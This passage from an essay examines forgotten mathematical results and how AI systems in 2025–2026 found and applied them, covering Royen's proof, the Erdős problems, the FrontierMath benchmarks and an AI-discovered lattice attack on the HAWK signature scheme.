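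This suggests that many of these papers went unused until they reached different readers, but it doesn't show that an outsider found them first. A specialist in a paper's own field might have revived it before other fields took it up. Eugene Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index, for example, became popular after his own later articles drew attention to it.

Citations are also a poor measure of use in mathematics. Johan Jensen's 1906 paper is one of the ten highest-scoring mathematics papers, with an awakening in 2006. Mathematicians had been using Jensen's inequality for most of the century in between, but they rarely cite the original source of a standard textbook result. We therefore can't tell from the scores how many of the old mathematics papers were latent results.

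### A proof that few experts read

In 2014 Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality, which experts had been trying to prove for decades. Most of them didn't hear about his proof for more than a year.

Suppose 95% of people are within a certain distance of the average weight, and 95% are within a certain distance of the average height. If weight and height were independent, 90.25% of people would be within both ranges. According to the Gaussian correlation inequality, correlation can only raise this share when the measurements follow a joint bell curve. Olive Dunn conjectured a version for statistical estimates in 1959. A more general version from 1972 concerns any two convex shapes that are symmetric about the same centre.

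Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) describes how experts came to expect a proof to come from geometry or some other advanced theory. Loren Pitt, who had proved the two-dimensional case in 1977, said he had perhaps been too attached to the geometric approach. Royen had worked in the pharmaceutical industry and specialised in gamma distributions, which describe the squares of measurements that follow a bell curve.

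Royen's proof divides the measurements into two groups and multiplies every correlation between the groups by a factor that rises from 0 to 1. At 0 the groups are independent, so the probability that all the measurements are in range is the product of the two groups' probabilities. At 1 it is the true joint probability. Royen only had to show that the probability never falls as the factor rises. He used a Laplace transform, a standard way of turning a complicated function into a simpler one, to write the probability's rate of change as a sum of terms that are never negative. This also proves the geometric version, because any symmetric convex shape can be cut out with symmetric strips, and each strip limits one measurement to a range.

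The blog post *it's in the literature* argues that the proof was already implicit in the literature, in formulas that medical statisticians knew but the mathematicians working on the problem didn't. Pitt said much the same about himself. But Royen had worked with such formulas for years before he noticed that the inequality could be extended to gamma distributions and saw how to calculate the derivative. He had to make a short adaptation as well as the connection, and he had a draft by that evening.

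Specialists missed Royen's proof less because of the mathematics than because they had reasons not to start reading it. Royen typed the paper in Microsoft Word, which mathematicians rarely use, and published it in the *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*, which few experts knew and whose website listed him as an editor. Several false proofs had already circulated. The mathematician Bo'az Klartag received three supposed proofs in one email, found a mistake in one, and set the others aside, including Royen's. But Donald Richards, who had worked on the problem for 30 years, saw at once that Royen had solved it.

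In December 2015, Latała and Matlak rewrote the argument for a wider audience in *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality*. They had found the original hard to follow because it covered more general distributions and left some calculations to the reader. Even so, Jin, Ke and Wang wrote in *Applications of Royen's Gaussian Correlation Inequality in high-dimensional testing* (2026) that the result was still largely unknown among statisticians. They used it to limit the rate of false alarms in a test that combines three statistics. An inequality from 1967 was enough for one of the three, but not for the combination.

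### What keeps people from making the connection

One obstacle is that researchers may describe related work in different terms. Dunn wrote about confidence intervals and Pitt about convex sets, so a search for either term could miss the other's work. Swanson could connect fish oil to Raynaud's because both literatures discussed blood viscosity. If each literature had used its own name for blood viscosity, a word search would have missed the connection.

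Readers can also miss a result's other uses when its author had a different purpose. Kani studied failed gluings to count curves, so a reader interested in ciphers had no obvious reason to care about them. Better search terms might not have helped, because someone first had to see that an exception in Kani's counting problem could serve as a test in cryptanalysis.

The rewards for searching old work are weak. Swanson wrote that people might neglect reviving old hypotheses because it seems to lack the novelty of a discovery. The odds of finding something useful are also poor. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years later becomes a sleeping beauty. Klartag's decision to stop after one bad proof was reasonable for someone with limited time, even though he missed the chance to see a correct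 one early.

Sometimes people know about a result but lack an algorithm that would make it useful, as with Gröbner bases and HFE before F5. A better search of the literature would not have shortened that delay.

The last obstacle is the amount there is to read, and the number of possible comparisons between papers grows much faster than the number of papers.

### The arithmetic of pairs

A literature of n papers contains about n²/2 pairs, so doubling the number of papers quadruples the number of pairs. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) analysed 41 million research articles from all fields, which form about 840 trillion pairs. A field with a tenth as many articles would have 8.4 trillion pairs, and someone who spent one second on each pair would need about 266,000 years.

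These figures overstate the difficulty for someone who already has a target. A cryptographer who wants to break one cipher can compare it with the 4.1 million papers in the smaller field instead of checking 8.4 trillion pairs. At one second per paper, this would take 47 days, although judging whether a theorem applies to a cipher takes longer than a second. The figures understate the difficulty when an attack needs several old results together, as the attack on SIKE did. The smaller field contains more than 10^19 sets of three papers.

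Most combinations are also worthless. Swanson counted 9,284 disease terms and 32,726 substance terms in a medical index, which make over 300 million pairs. In a pilot test he checked 846 pairs, made mostly from randomly chosen terms, and found no articles for 789 of them. In a pair with no articles, the substance is far more likely to be irrelevant to the disease than to be an undiscovered treatment for it.

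Computers can shorten the list. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, replicated the fish-oil discovery and developed search methods to support others like it. But specialists may still have many suggestions to check. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program ranked possible connections by the number of intermediate terms they shared. Magnesium came 166th for migraine and fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's, and a more elaborate measure ranked both lower.

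### Whether broad combinations lead to important work

Even if people could search all these pairs, the results might not matter much. Li and colleagues found that papers combining more distant areas of knowledge tend to be less disruptive. This held in every broad field and period they examined, and for teams of every size.

They measured the breadth of a paper by the journals in its reference list. A paper scores highly if it cites pairs of journals that rarely appear together. To measure disruption, they looked at later papers that cite the paper, its references or both. The disruption index is

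D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ),

where Nᵢ later papers cite only the paper itself, Nⱼ cite both it and its references, and Nₖ cite only its references. If the numbers are 6, 2 and 2, D is 0.4. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, because most later authors cited it without the work it had built on. The 2001 draft of the human genome scores slightly below zero.

The negative relationship also held when they measured breadth by the references' subjects instead of their journals. To rule out differences between scientists, they compared preprints and published versions of 3,382 papers. Papers whose references became more varied tended to become less disruptive. But revisions often add references, and a longer list gives later authors more chances to cite one of them, which by itself can lower D.

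Their explanation is that an idea displaces another by doing the same job better, so it usually comes from the same topic. Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers has a score of 0.71, and all seven of its references were standard works in mathematics and logic. *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2024), a shorter version of the argument, gives the example of a microwave oven with a television in it, which would be new but would replace neither appliance. It concludes that skill at combining ideas may not be enough for AI to produce breakthroughs.

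Earlier evidence was more favourable to broad combinations. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 study of 17.9 million papers, in which papers citing unusual combinations of journals tended to receive more citations. They argue that citations mainly measure how widely people apply a paper, so a highly cited paper can still be less disruptive.

None of this is strong evidence against there being many latent results. The studies cover only papers that people wrote, so they miss connections that nobody has made. Many useful connections also wouldn't count as broad. For example, Wiener's attack on RSA used continued fractions from a computer science textbook, and Royen proved a statistical conjecture with statistical formulas.

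The disruption index would also miss some of the most valuable connections. Researchers who build on the SIKE attack have good reason to also cite Kani's theorem or the original SIDH paper, which increases Nⱼ and lowers the attack's score. A proof of an old conjecture can likewise be important even if researchers keep citing earlier work.

The findings are more relevant to what kind of advance to expect. If they hold for latent results, most latent results would settle existing questions or extend existing methods, and few would replace a major theory. This matters less for ciphers, because an attack that changes nothing in mathematics can still do serious damage if many people rely on the cipher.

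## How AI systems find and apply forgotten results in mathematics

AI systems can search far more mathematical literature than any person could read. To use a forgotten result, they also have to describe the problem in terms that lead to the right paper, recognise that the result applies, adapt it and check the proof. The best record of how well they do this comes from the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which people have been giving to language models since 2025.

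### From a problem to a checked proof

If someone in 2015 had asked a modern language model to break SIDH, a search for ways to recover an isogeny from the images of torsion points would mostly have returned papers by other cryptographers. Kani wrote about genus-2 curves, so the model would first have had to restate the problem in other terms. It could describe the public data as a map between two curves, as a subgroup of their product, or as the surface you get by dividing the product by that subgroup. Only the last two descriptions lead towards Kani's work. This step fails when finding the right restatement is itself the insight. A model that produced the question of when such a surface is a product would have been close to the attack before reading any papers.

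The system then looks for texts with a similar meaning. An embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages about the same thing get similar lists even if they share no words. The system converts its query the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest lists. With 1,000 numbers per list, comparing a query with 476,000 papers takes 476 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second. The developer Colin Snyder built this kind of search into Star Fleet Math, a system for solving open problems. It can use plain English queries to search a large collection of formal theorems, and it also has an index of preprints and code.

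Retrieval by meaning favours papers on the same topic, but the useful theorem may be about something else. A one-line remark in a long paper is also easy to miss, because the paper's list of numbers mostly reflects the rest of the text. The index may not contain the paper either. The preprint server arXiv, for example, opened in 1991, so an index of its preprints leaves out most older mathematics. A model can instead draw on its training, but then it may misstate a theorem or fail to give its source.

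When the system reads the candidates, it has to check that their definitions match the problem's. Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, often made mistakes at this step. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that it confused different valid meanings of terms such as "convolution" and "completeness" because nobody had told it which conventions the problems used.

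Adapting the result takes the most mathematical skill, and a model may give up too early. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs in their early twenties, tried GPT-5.2 on batches of Erdős problems. They told Quanta Magazine (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*) that the model made little progress when they told it the answer was unknown, but did better when they suggested the problem was easier than it was.

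Finally, someone has to check the proof. Experts are scarce, and they don't always agree. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to Erdős problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because it justified an important step only by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published the answer from a different run.

The alternative is Lean, a language in which people write proofs in so much detail that a small program can check every step. This removes doubt about whether the proof is correct, but the formal statement may not express what the problem's author meant. Forgotten results are also harder to use in Lean because its library contains only a small part of published mathematics. To use an obscure theorem from 1997, a system may first have to prove it in Lean.

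### Searching without a target

All these steps begin with a problem that someone wants to solve. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern proposed a system that would work without one. It would draw two concepts at random from its memory and ask a model for a non-obvious connection between them. A second model would score the answer for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The system would store the few ideas that scored well and could draw them again later, so it could combine three or more concepts while drawing only two at a time. Gwern based the proposal on the way people suddenly think of something unrelated to what they are doing.

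This method is expensive because the system has to process every pair it draws, and almost all of them are useless. Gwern calls this expense the "daydreaming tax". His very rough guess, based on human thinking, is that it could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use. He doubts that drawing only related concepts would be an easy way to save money, since the most valuable connections may be between concepts that seem unrelated.

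Comparing every pair of papers in a whole scientific literature would cost much more. A field of 4.1 million papers has 8.4 trillion pairs, so if a model could examine a pair for a hundredth of a cent, examining every pair once would cost about $840 million. Comparing a single problem with every paper at the same price would cost $410.

The critic also has to be extremely accurate. If one pair in a million is useful and the critic wrongly accepts one useless pair in a thousand, it will pass about a thousand bad ideas for every good one. A proof checker can reject most of these automatically when there is a target, but without a target it has nothing to check, because nobody has said what the idea is supposed to prove.

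### What "open" means on the Erdős list

Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before he died in 1996. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to collect them, and by early 2026 it listed 1,179, of which 483 were marked as solved.

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and it gave him a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. An OpenAI executive at first wrongly announced on social media that the model had solved ten unsolved problems.

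The mistake was easy to make because Bloom's site labelled all ten "open". According to a paper quoted by Feng and colleagues, the label in practice means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a solution and not found one, not that experts have tried to solve the problem and failed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI systems later solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular.

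Literature identification means finding a published solution to a problem that was thought to be open. It is useful, but it usually doesn't use up a latent result. If the earlier author knew which problem the paper solved, the connection had already been made and was later forgotten. But if the author didn't know, the result was latent in the fullest sense, because only the connection to the problem was missing.

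By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October, mostly by searching the literature, according to Scientific American. In many other cases, models had combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician. The number theorist Andrew Sutherland, who wrote about the SIKE attack in 2023, told the magazine that a model had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. His experience is closer to using a latent result than most of the changes on Bloom's site are.

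### Aletheia's 700 problems

Unlike most reports of AI successes, the one by Feng and colleagues includes the failures. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Aletheia's built-in verifier, which checks answers in ordinary mathematical language, passed 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians, mostly non-specialists in the relevant areas, quickly reduced these to 27. Specialists then examined the 27 closely and consulted outside experts about whether the solutions were new. Only 13 correctly answered the intended problem.

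The graders definitively judged 200 of the 212 answers, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, so the verifier had let through far more wrong answers than right ones. Of the correct answers, 50 depended on an interpretation that Erdős hadn't meant, which often made the problem trivial. Aletheia was not the source of all these misreadings. It found a correct, non-trivial solution to problem 75 as the website stated it, but the website had accurately copied the statement from a paper in which Erdős misstated his own problem.

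The version of the paper from 5 February 2026 divides the 13 successes into four classes.

| Class | Problems | What Aletheia did |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | 652, 1051 | Found what seems to be the first solution |
| Partial solution | 654, 1040 | Solved one part of a problem with several parts |
| Independent rediscovery | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | Found a solution that people later located in the literature |
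| Literature identification | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | Found an explicit published solution |

The first two classes contain four apparently new solutions. The team had at one stage counted nine, but the number fell as they searched the literature, asked outside experts and heard from readers. None of the reductions was due to a mathematical error. The team spent the most time looking for earlier solutions and working out whether an answer addressed the intended problem.

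Aletheia solved Problem 652, which asks about distances between points in the plane, by immediately reducing it to published results. This is a clear example of a latent result that needed only to be connected to the problem. Problem 1089 may be an even clearer one. Its answer was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering a question of Erdős's. If he had already asked it, the wait was about 44 years, four times as long as for SIKE. The longer wait is not surprising, because far fewer people were trying to answer the question than to break SIKE.

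Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had remained open because they were obscure rather than hard. None of the four new solutions would have made a research paper by itself, and some were no harder than a student exercise for anyone who knew the literature. Only the solution to problem 1051 led to a paper, after mathematicians worked with AI systems to generalise it. The team thought it plausible that people had found all of these solutions years earlier and not bothered to publish them.

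### Lookup, memory or a new proof

When a model produces a correct proof, it may have looked the proof up, reproduced it from training or worked it out. A record of the model's searches and reasoning can reveal that it looked the proof up. Telling whether it reproduced the proof from training or worked it out is much harder, because a model can reproduce an argument without naming its source or showing any sign of having seen it before.

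Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning for the four independent rediscoveries and found no sign that it had taken the solutions directly from the literature. They couldn't rule out that it had absorbed them in training, perhaps through another text, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Such sources can be hard to spot. Aletheia found a simple counterexample for Problem 397, and other people later found the same one with GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

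People can also mistake an old result for a new one. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333 and wrote that he and Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had found the published solution earlier that month, but the team had not yet announced its results.

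Barreto and Price were more successful with problem 728 in January 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that GPT-5.2 had solved it more or less autonomously and that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had published the result before, although people found similar results with similar proofs. He noted that in most earlier cases someone had later found a published solution. Barreto stressed that the arguments for 728 and several other problems closely follow earlier human ones. The model seems to have drawn on work by Carl Pomerance for problems 401, 728 and 729. These are plausible cases of a model adapting a published method to a problem that the method's author hadn't solved.

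A proof that differs from the published one is some evidence that the model didn't copy. Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 281, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quoted Tao as saying that the new proof was "rather different" from earlier ones that might have influenced it. Feng and colleagues also count the argument as new, but not the result. Dates can provide stronger evidence, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written before its training data ended, though it may still have memorised every idea in that proof.

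A successful lookup can also surprise the person who set the problem. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known but unpublished answers. No model had solved it before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in a preliminary analysis, the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know of the preprint. Although the answer was already known, the case resembles the use of a latent result because the model seems to have found a published shortcut that an expert on the problem had missed.

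Researchers have tried to keep AI systems from looking up answers by testing them on theorems the researchers have proved but not published. The mathematician Martin Hairer contributed such a problem to the first round of the First Proof project in February 2026, but people soon found a partial proof in an archived copy of his website. In the October round, according to First Proof (2026), the best system solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. Reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. So even when a model uses an old result correctly, a reader may have to search the literature to find out which one.

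How much this uncertainty matters for an insight overhang depends on the case. A model that reproduces a published solution to the same problem doesn't use up a latent result, but one that recalls an argument from a different problem and successfully applies it here does, whether or not it also recalls the source.

### Success rates on unselected problems

In the early trials, people tried whole lists of problems instead of choosing promising ones, and most attempts failed. Aletheia answered 1.9% of its 700 problems correctly and found something new on about 0.6%. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven keep a database of attempts on Erdős problems, and The Decoder reported in January 2026 that one or two per cent had succeeded, mostly on easier problems. Tao warned that people rarely publish negative results, while positive ones spread quickly.

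Their website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, has one label for answers that fit a problem's wording but not its intended meaning, and another, "trivial", for answers that follow immediately from known remarks or standard results. A trivial answer can still be a latent result if nobody had noticed that the known result applied, though it may be disappointing as mathematics.

Requiring proofs in Lean didn't raise the rate much. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that another Google DeepMind agent resolved 9 of 353 formally stated Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. It did better on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, proving 44 out of 492. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine Erdős statements came from seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of those. One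 of the others depends on what Erdős meant by "density", and the agent settled two readings but a third is still open.

A low rate doesn't show that few latent results exist, because a stronger system may succeed where a weaker one failed. Problem 1 was still open when Aletheia worked through the list, and a newer model disproved Erdős's conjecture less than a year later.

### From forgotten problems to famous ones

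During 2026, AI systems began to solve well-known open problems. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. The SIKE attack also connected distant fields, but this result required more than finding the connection. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman called the construction "intimidating", and Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

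To measure this ability systematically, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős. From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting. Most had received a great deal of attention. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean without human help, in a single attempt costing at most $300 and lasting at most 72 hours. A separate program checks that the system has proved or disproved the original statement without altering it, for example by changing a definition to make it trivially true.

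In the first results, from September, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets in less systematic attempts, which brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

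These solutions don't look like forgotten theorems. One of them proves the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which says that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every tree (a connected network without loops) with k points. For instance, a network of ten points and more than ten links must contain every tree with four points.

The proof is based on counting, for each ordering of the n points, how many points are linked to the first. If the network has m links, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)! over all orderings, because each link is counted once in every ordering that begins at one of its two ends. Induction shows that if the network doesn't contain some tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both expressions by 2(n − 1)! shows that m is at most (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more links than that must contain the tree.

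Induction and counting were as familiar in 1962 as they are now, so the missing step was a short new idea, as it was in the attack on Rainbow.

Problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, concerns sets of numbers in which every choice of numbers has a different sum, a property that knapsack ciphers also need. The sets 3, 5, 6, 7 and 1, 2, 4, 8 both have this property, but the first has a smaller largest number than the second, which consists of powers of two. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by using matrices to construct sets whose largest number falls below any chosen fraction of 2^n. When Bloom tried to understand the proof, he found it more natural to rewrite it in terms of lattices.

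GPT-6 Astra also gave three elementary proofs of problem 126 that seem to be distinct. A model that had memorised one proof would be less likely to produce three.

Access to more literature may not have helped much. In the benchmark, the systems could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics preprints dated up to 2022. In an earlier test on the 492 integer-sequence conjectures, access to the same collection did not change accuracy. This is only weak evidence that searching the literature doesn't help, because few people may have written about those sequences, and the models had probably seen many of the preprints in training.

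By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. In December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved in recent months, including the Riemann hypothesis.

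Mathematicians don't yet know how much of the mathematics in all these proofs is old. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of GPT-6 Astra's five. The problem is about how many links a network can have before it must contain a given pattern. Researchers had already proved many special cases, and Bloom expects it will take some time to work out how the new proof relates to theirs.

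## AI attacks on cryptographic schemes in 2026

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a scheme that NIST was considering as a signature standard. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack by combining several recent papers with an elementary fact about the number system that HAWK uses. Cryptographers can date almost every ingredient of the attack.

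### A signature scheme that hides a grid

Léo Ducas and three colleagues published the signature scheme HAWK in 2022. In May 2026, NIST advanced nine schemes to the third round of its competition for additional post-quantum signatures. HAWK was the only one built on lattices, according to The Hacker News. NIST liked that it is fast and needs only whole-number arithmetic.

Whereas other lattice schemes rely on random-looking structures, HAWK disguises a very regular lattice, as Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* explains. This lattice is the square grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. In two dimensions, the signer might choose the secret basis vectors (2, 1) and (5, 3), which generate the whole grid. She publishes only their squared lengths, 5 and 34, and their inner product, 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13. These numbers determine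 the lattice's shape but not its orientation, so nobody can read the vectors' coordinates directly from them.

To sign a message, the signer converts it into a target point and uses her secret basis to find a lattice point close to it. Anyone can use the public numbers to check the distance. An attacker could also sign if she knew which combinations of the basis vectors have length 1. She needs whole numbers x and y that satisfy 5x² + 26xy + 34y² = 1, such as x = 3 and y = −1, which give 3(2, 1) − (5, 3) = (1, 0).

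The lattice isomorphism problem is the task of matching a disguised lattice to a known one. You can solve it by trial and error in two dimensions, but HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the versions meant for real use, use lattices with 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. The designers also published HAWK-256, which uses 512 dimensions, as a challenge for attackers.

### What a symmetry gives away

In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, who is one of HAWK's designers, showed that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of the disguised lattice could recover the key much faster. In the small example, changing the sign of the second coordinate is such a symmetry, because it maps the grid onto itself and preserves every length. It turns x copies of the first secret basis vector plus y copies of the second into 11x + 30y copies of the first plus −4x − 11y copies of the second.

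If the attacker learned these four coefficients, she could solve a linear equation instead of searching in two dimensions. The points that the symmetry leaves in place satisfy 11x + 30y = x, which gives x = −3y. The smallest nonzero solution, x = 3 and y = −1, is the vector of length 1 that she wanted.

With HAWK's real parameters, the points that a symmetry leaves in place form a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, where short vectors are much easier to find. Van Gent and Pulles proved that this works for every symmetry outside a small family that was already public and useless to an attacker. But they had no way to find any other symmetry from a public key, and they said their result did not affect HAWK at the time.

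### The map from ζ to −ζ

HAWK keeps its keys short by packing many coordinates into each entry of a small matrix. Each entry has the form c₀ + c₁ζ + … + cₙ₋₁ζⁿ⁻¹, where the coefficients are whole numbers, ζ is a number whose nth power is −1, and n is the number in the scheme's name. The secret key is a 2 × 2 matrix B of such entries with determinant 1. The public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is B with its rows and columns swapped and ζ replaced by 1/ζ. Q corresponds to the numbers 5, 13 and 34 in the small example.

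The map that cryptographers write as τ replaces ζ with −ζ, which changes the sign of the odd powers and leaves the even powers the same. For n = 4, it takes 3 + 2ζ − ζ² + 5ζ³ to 3 − 2ζ − ζ² − 5ζ³. Because n is even, (−ζ)ⁿ = ζⁿ = −1, so τ preserves addition and multiplication.

In the hidden grid, τ changes the signs of half the coordinates, so it is the kind of symmetry van Gent and Pulles needed. In the public description of the lattice, the same symmetry sends x to Vτ(x), where V = B⁻¹τ(B). The attacker can't compute V from this formula because she doesn't know B. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows how she can find V from the public key alone.

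Applying the symmetry twice returns every point to where it started, so τ(V) is the inverse of V. You find the inverse of a 2 × 2 matrix with determinant 1 by swapping its diagonal entries and changing the signs of the other two, so this condition gives linear equations for the coefficients of V. The symmetry also preserves lengths, so V\*QV = τ(Q). This equation is quadratic in V, but it becomes linear if you multiply both sides by the inverse of V\* and replace the inverse of V with τ(V).

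V has four entries with n coefficients each, so the attacker has 4n unknown whole numbers and a set of linear equations she can write down from Q. The solutions form a lattice of only n dimensions, and V is one of its shortest vectors. For HAWK-256, the lattice has 258 shortest vectors, and she can recognise V and −V among them by which coefficients are odd. τ only changes the signs of coefficients, which never turns an even number into an odd one, so B and τ(B) have odd coefficients in the same places. V must therefore have the same pattern of odd coefficients as the identity matrix.

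The attacker still has to find those shortest vectors. The new lattice is another disguised grid, with a spacing of 1 in n/2 + 1 directions and √2 in the rest. In 2023 Ducas published an algorithm that recovers a disguised square grid by working on two halves of the basis in turn, so it only has to find shortest vectors in about half the lattice's dimensions. The algorithm also works on the new lattice, though the proof needs some changes. Once the attacker has V, van Gent and Pulles's method gives her a lattice of n dimensions, and Ducas's algorithm extracts an equivalent secret key from it.

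Ducas's algorithm did not threaten HAWK by itself, because applying it directly to the public lattice requires finding shortest vectors in n + 1 dimensions, which is slower than the attack HAWK's designers had already allowed for. The symmetry reduces the dimension to n/2 + 1.

| Version | Dimension of the hardest step before | Dimension now | Cost before | Cost now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
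| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The figures for the work needed to attack the two larger versions are upper limits based on a proved bound on the number of steps. With the less rigorous estimates that designers normally use, Straznickas and Weis put the work at about 2^81 and 2^147, roughly half as many bits as before. Both attacks are still far from practical. For HAWK-256, their paper gives an earlier figure of 2^62, slightly less than the 2^64 that Anthropic announced.

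### Sixty hours and $100,000

According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), several copies of Mythos Preview ran together in a closed environment with mathematical software and a collection of published cryptography papers. They first reviewed the literature extensively, then alternated between mathematical reasoning and computational experiments. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

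The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. Anthropic says they mostly gave project management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. Two copies of the model explored the key idea. One dismissed it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and after exchanging more messages they agreed that they had an attack. Having the right papers was therefore not enough to find it.

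Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They reviewed it and pointed out where parts of it came from, which Straznickas and Weis say is harder to establish when AI has done much of the work. Anthropic also released a program that anyone can use to test the result on HAWK-256. The program recovers a key in an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, then signs a message with that key and checks the signature with HAWK's official software.

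On 29 July HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the problem an attacker has to solve, and they withdrew the scheme. Doubling the parameters would have made it too inefficient to compete.

### HAWK by the same test as the older breaks

The map from ζ to −ζ comes from nineteenth-century algebra, but everything else is recent. HAWK dates from 2022, Ducas's algorithm from 2023, and van Gent and Pulles's method, the final piece, from 2025. All the pieces were therefore available for at most about a year and a half before the attack was found, compared with 11 years for SIKE.

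Finding the attack took more than spotting a connection to earlier work. Even with van Gent and Pulles's paper and a hint to try ζ → −ζ, a specialist would have had to think of the linear equations for V, work out what kind of lattice their solutions form, and repair Ducas's proof, part of which fails for that lattice. But most of these arguments take only a few lines, so the attack fits best with those on SIKE and the anomalous curves, as a short adaptation.

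Van Gent told Leiden University that, looking back, only one modest step had been missing. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, which he credited to researchers such as van Gent. He added that a person reached similar results later that week, though the university's article doesn't say whether that person had already seen Anthropic's paper. Van Gent and Ducas were judging in hindsight, and only two months earlier NIST's experts had written that existing techniques appeared not to apply to HAWK's number system.

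In a workshop talk in August, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) said that HAWK's designers knew most of the attack's ingredients well. Two of the designers had helped to create them. The attack is therefore poor evidence that AI systems find forgotten theorems by reading more widely than people do, and better evidence that they can work through combinations of familiar tools that specialists haven't yet tried. The cryptographer Matthew Green similarly wrote in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" and extends well-known tools.

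Earlier attacks on the same problem used a different map, from ζ to 1/ζ, and Straznickas and Weis knew of no previous attack of this type that used any other. With 1/ζ, the equations restrict V less and their solutions form a lattice of 3n/2 dimensions instead of n, so the attack is much weaker. If HAWK had used a number system based on an odd prime instead of a power of two, 1/ζ would have been the only map available. As with supersingular and anomalous curves, the full attack depends on a convenient choice that the designers could have avoided.

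### Cryptographers working on HAWK in the same months

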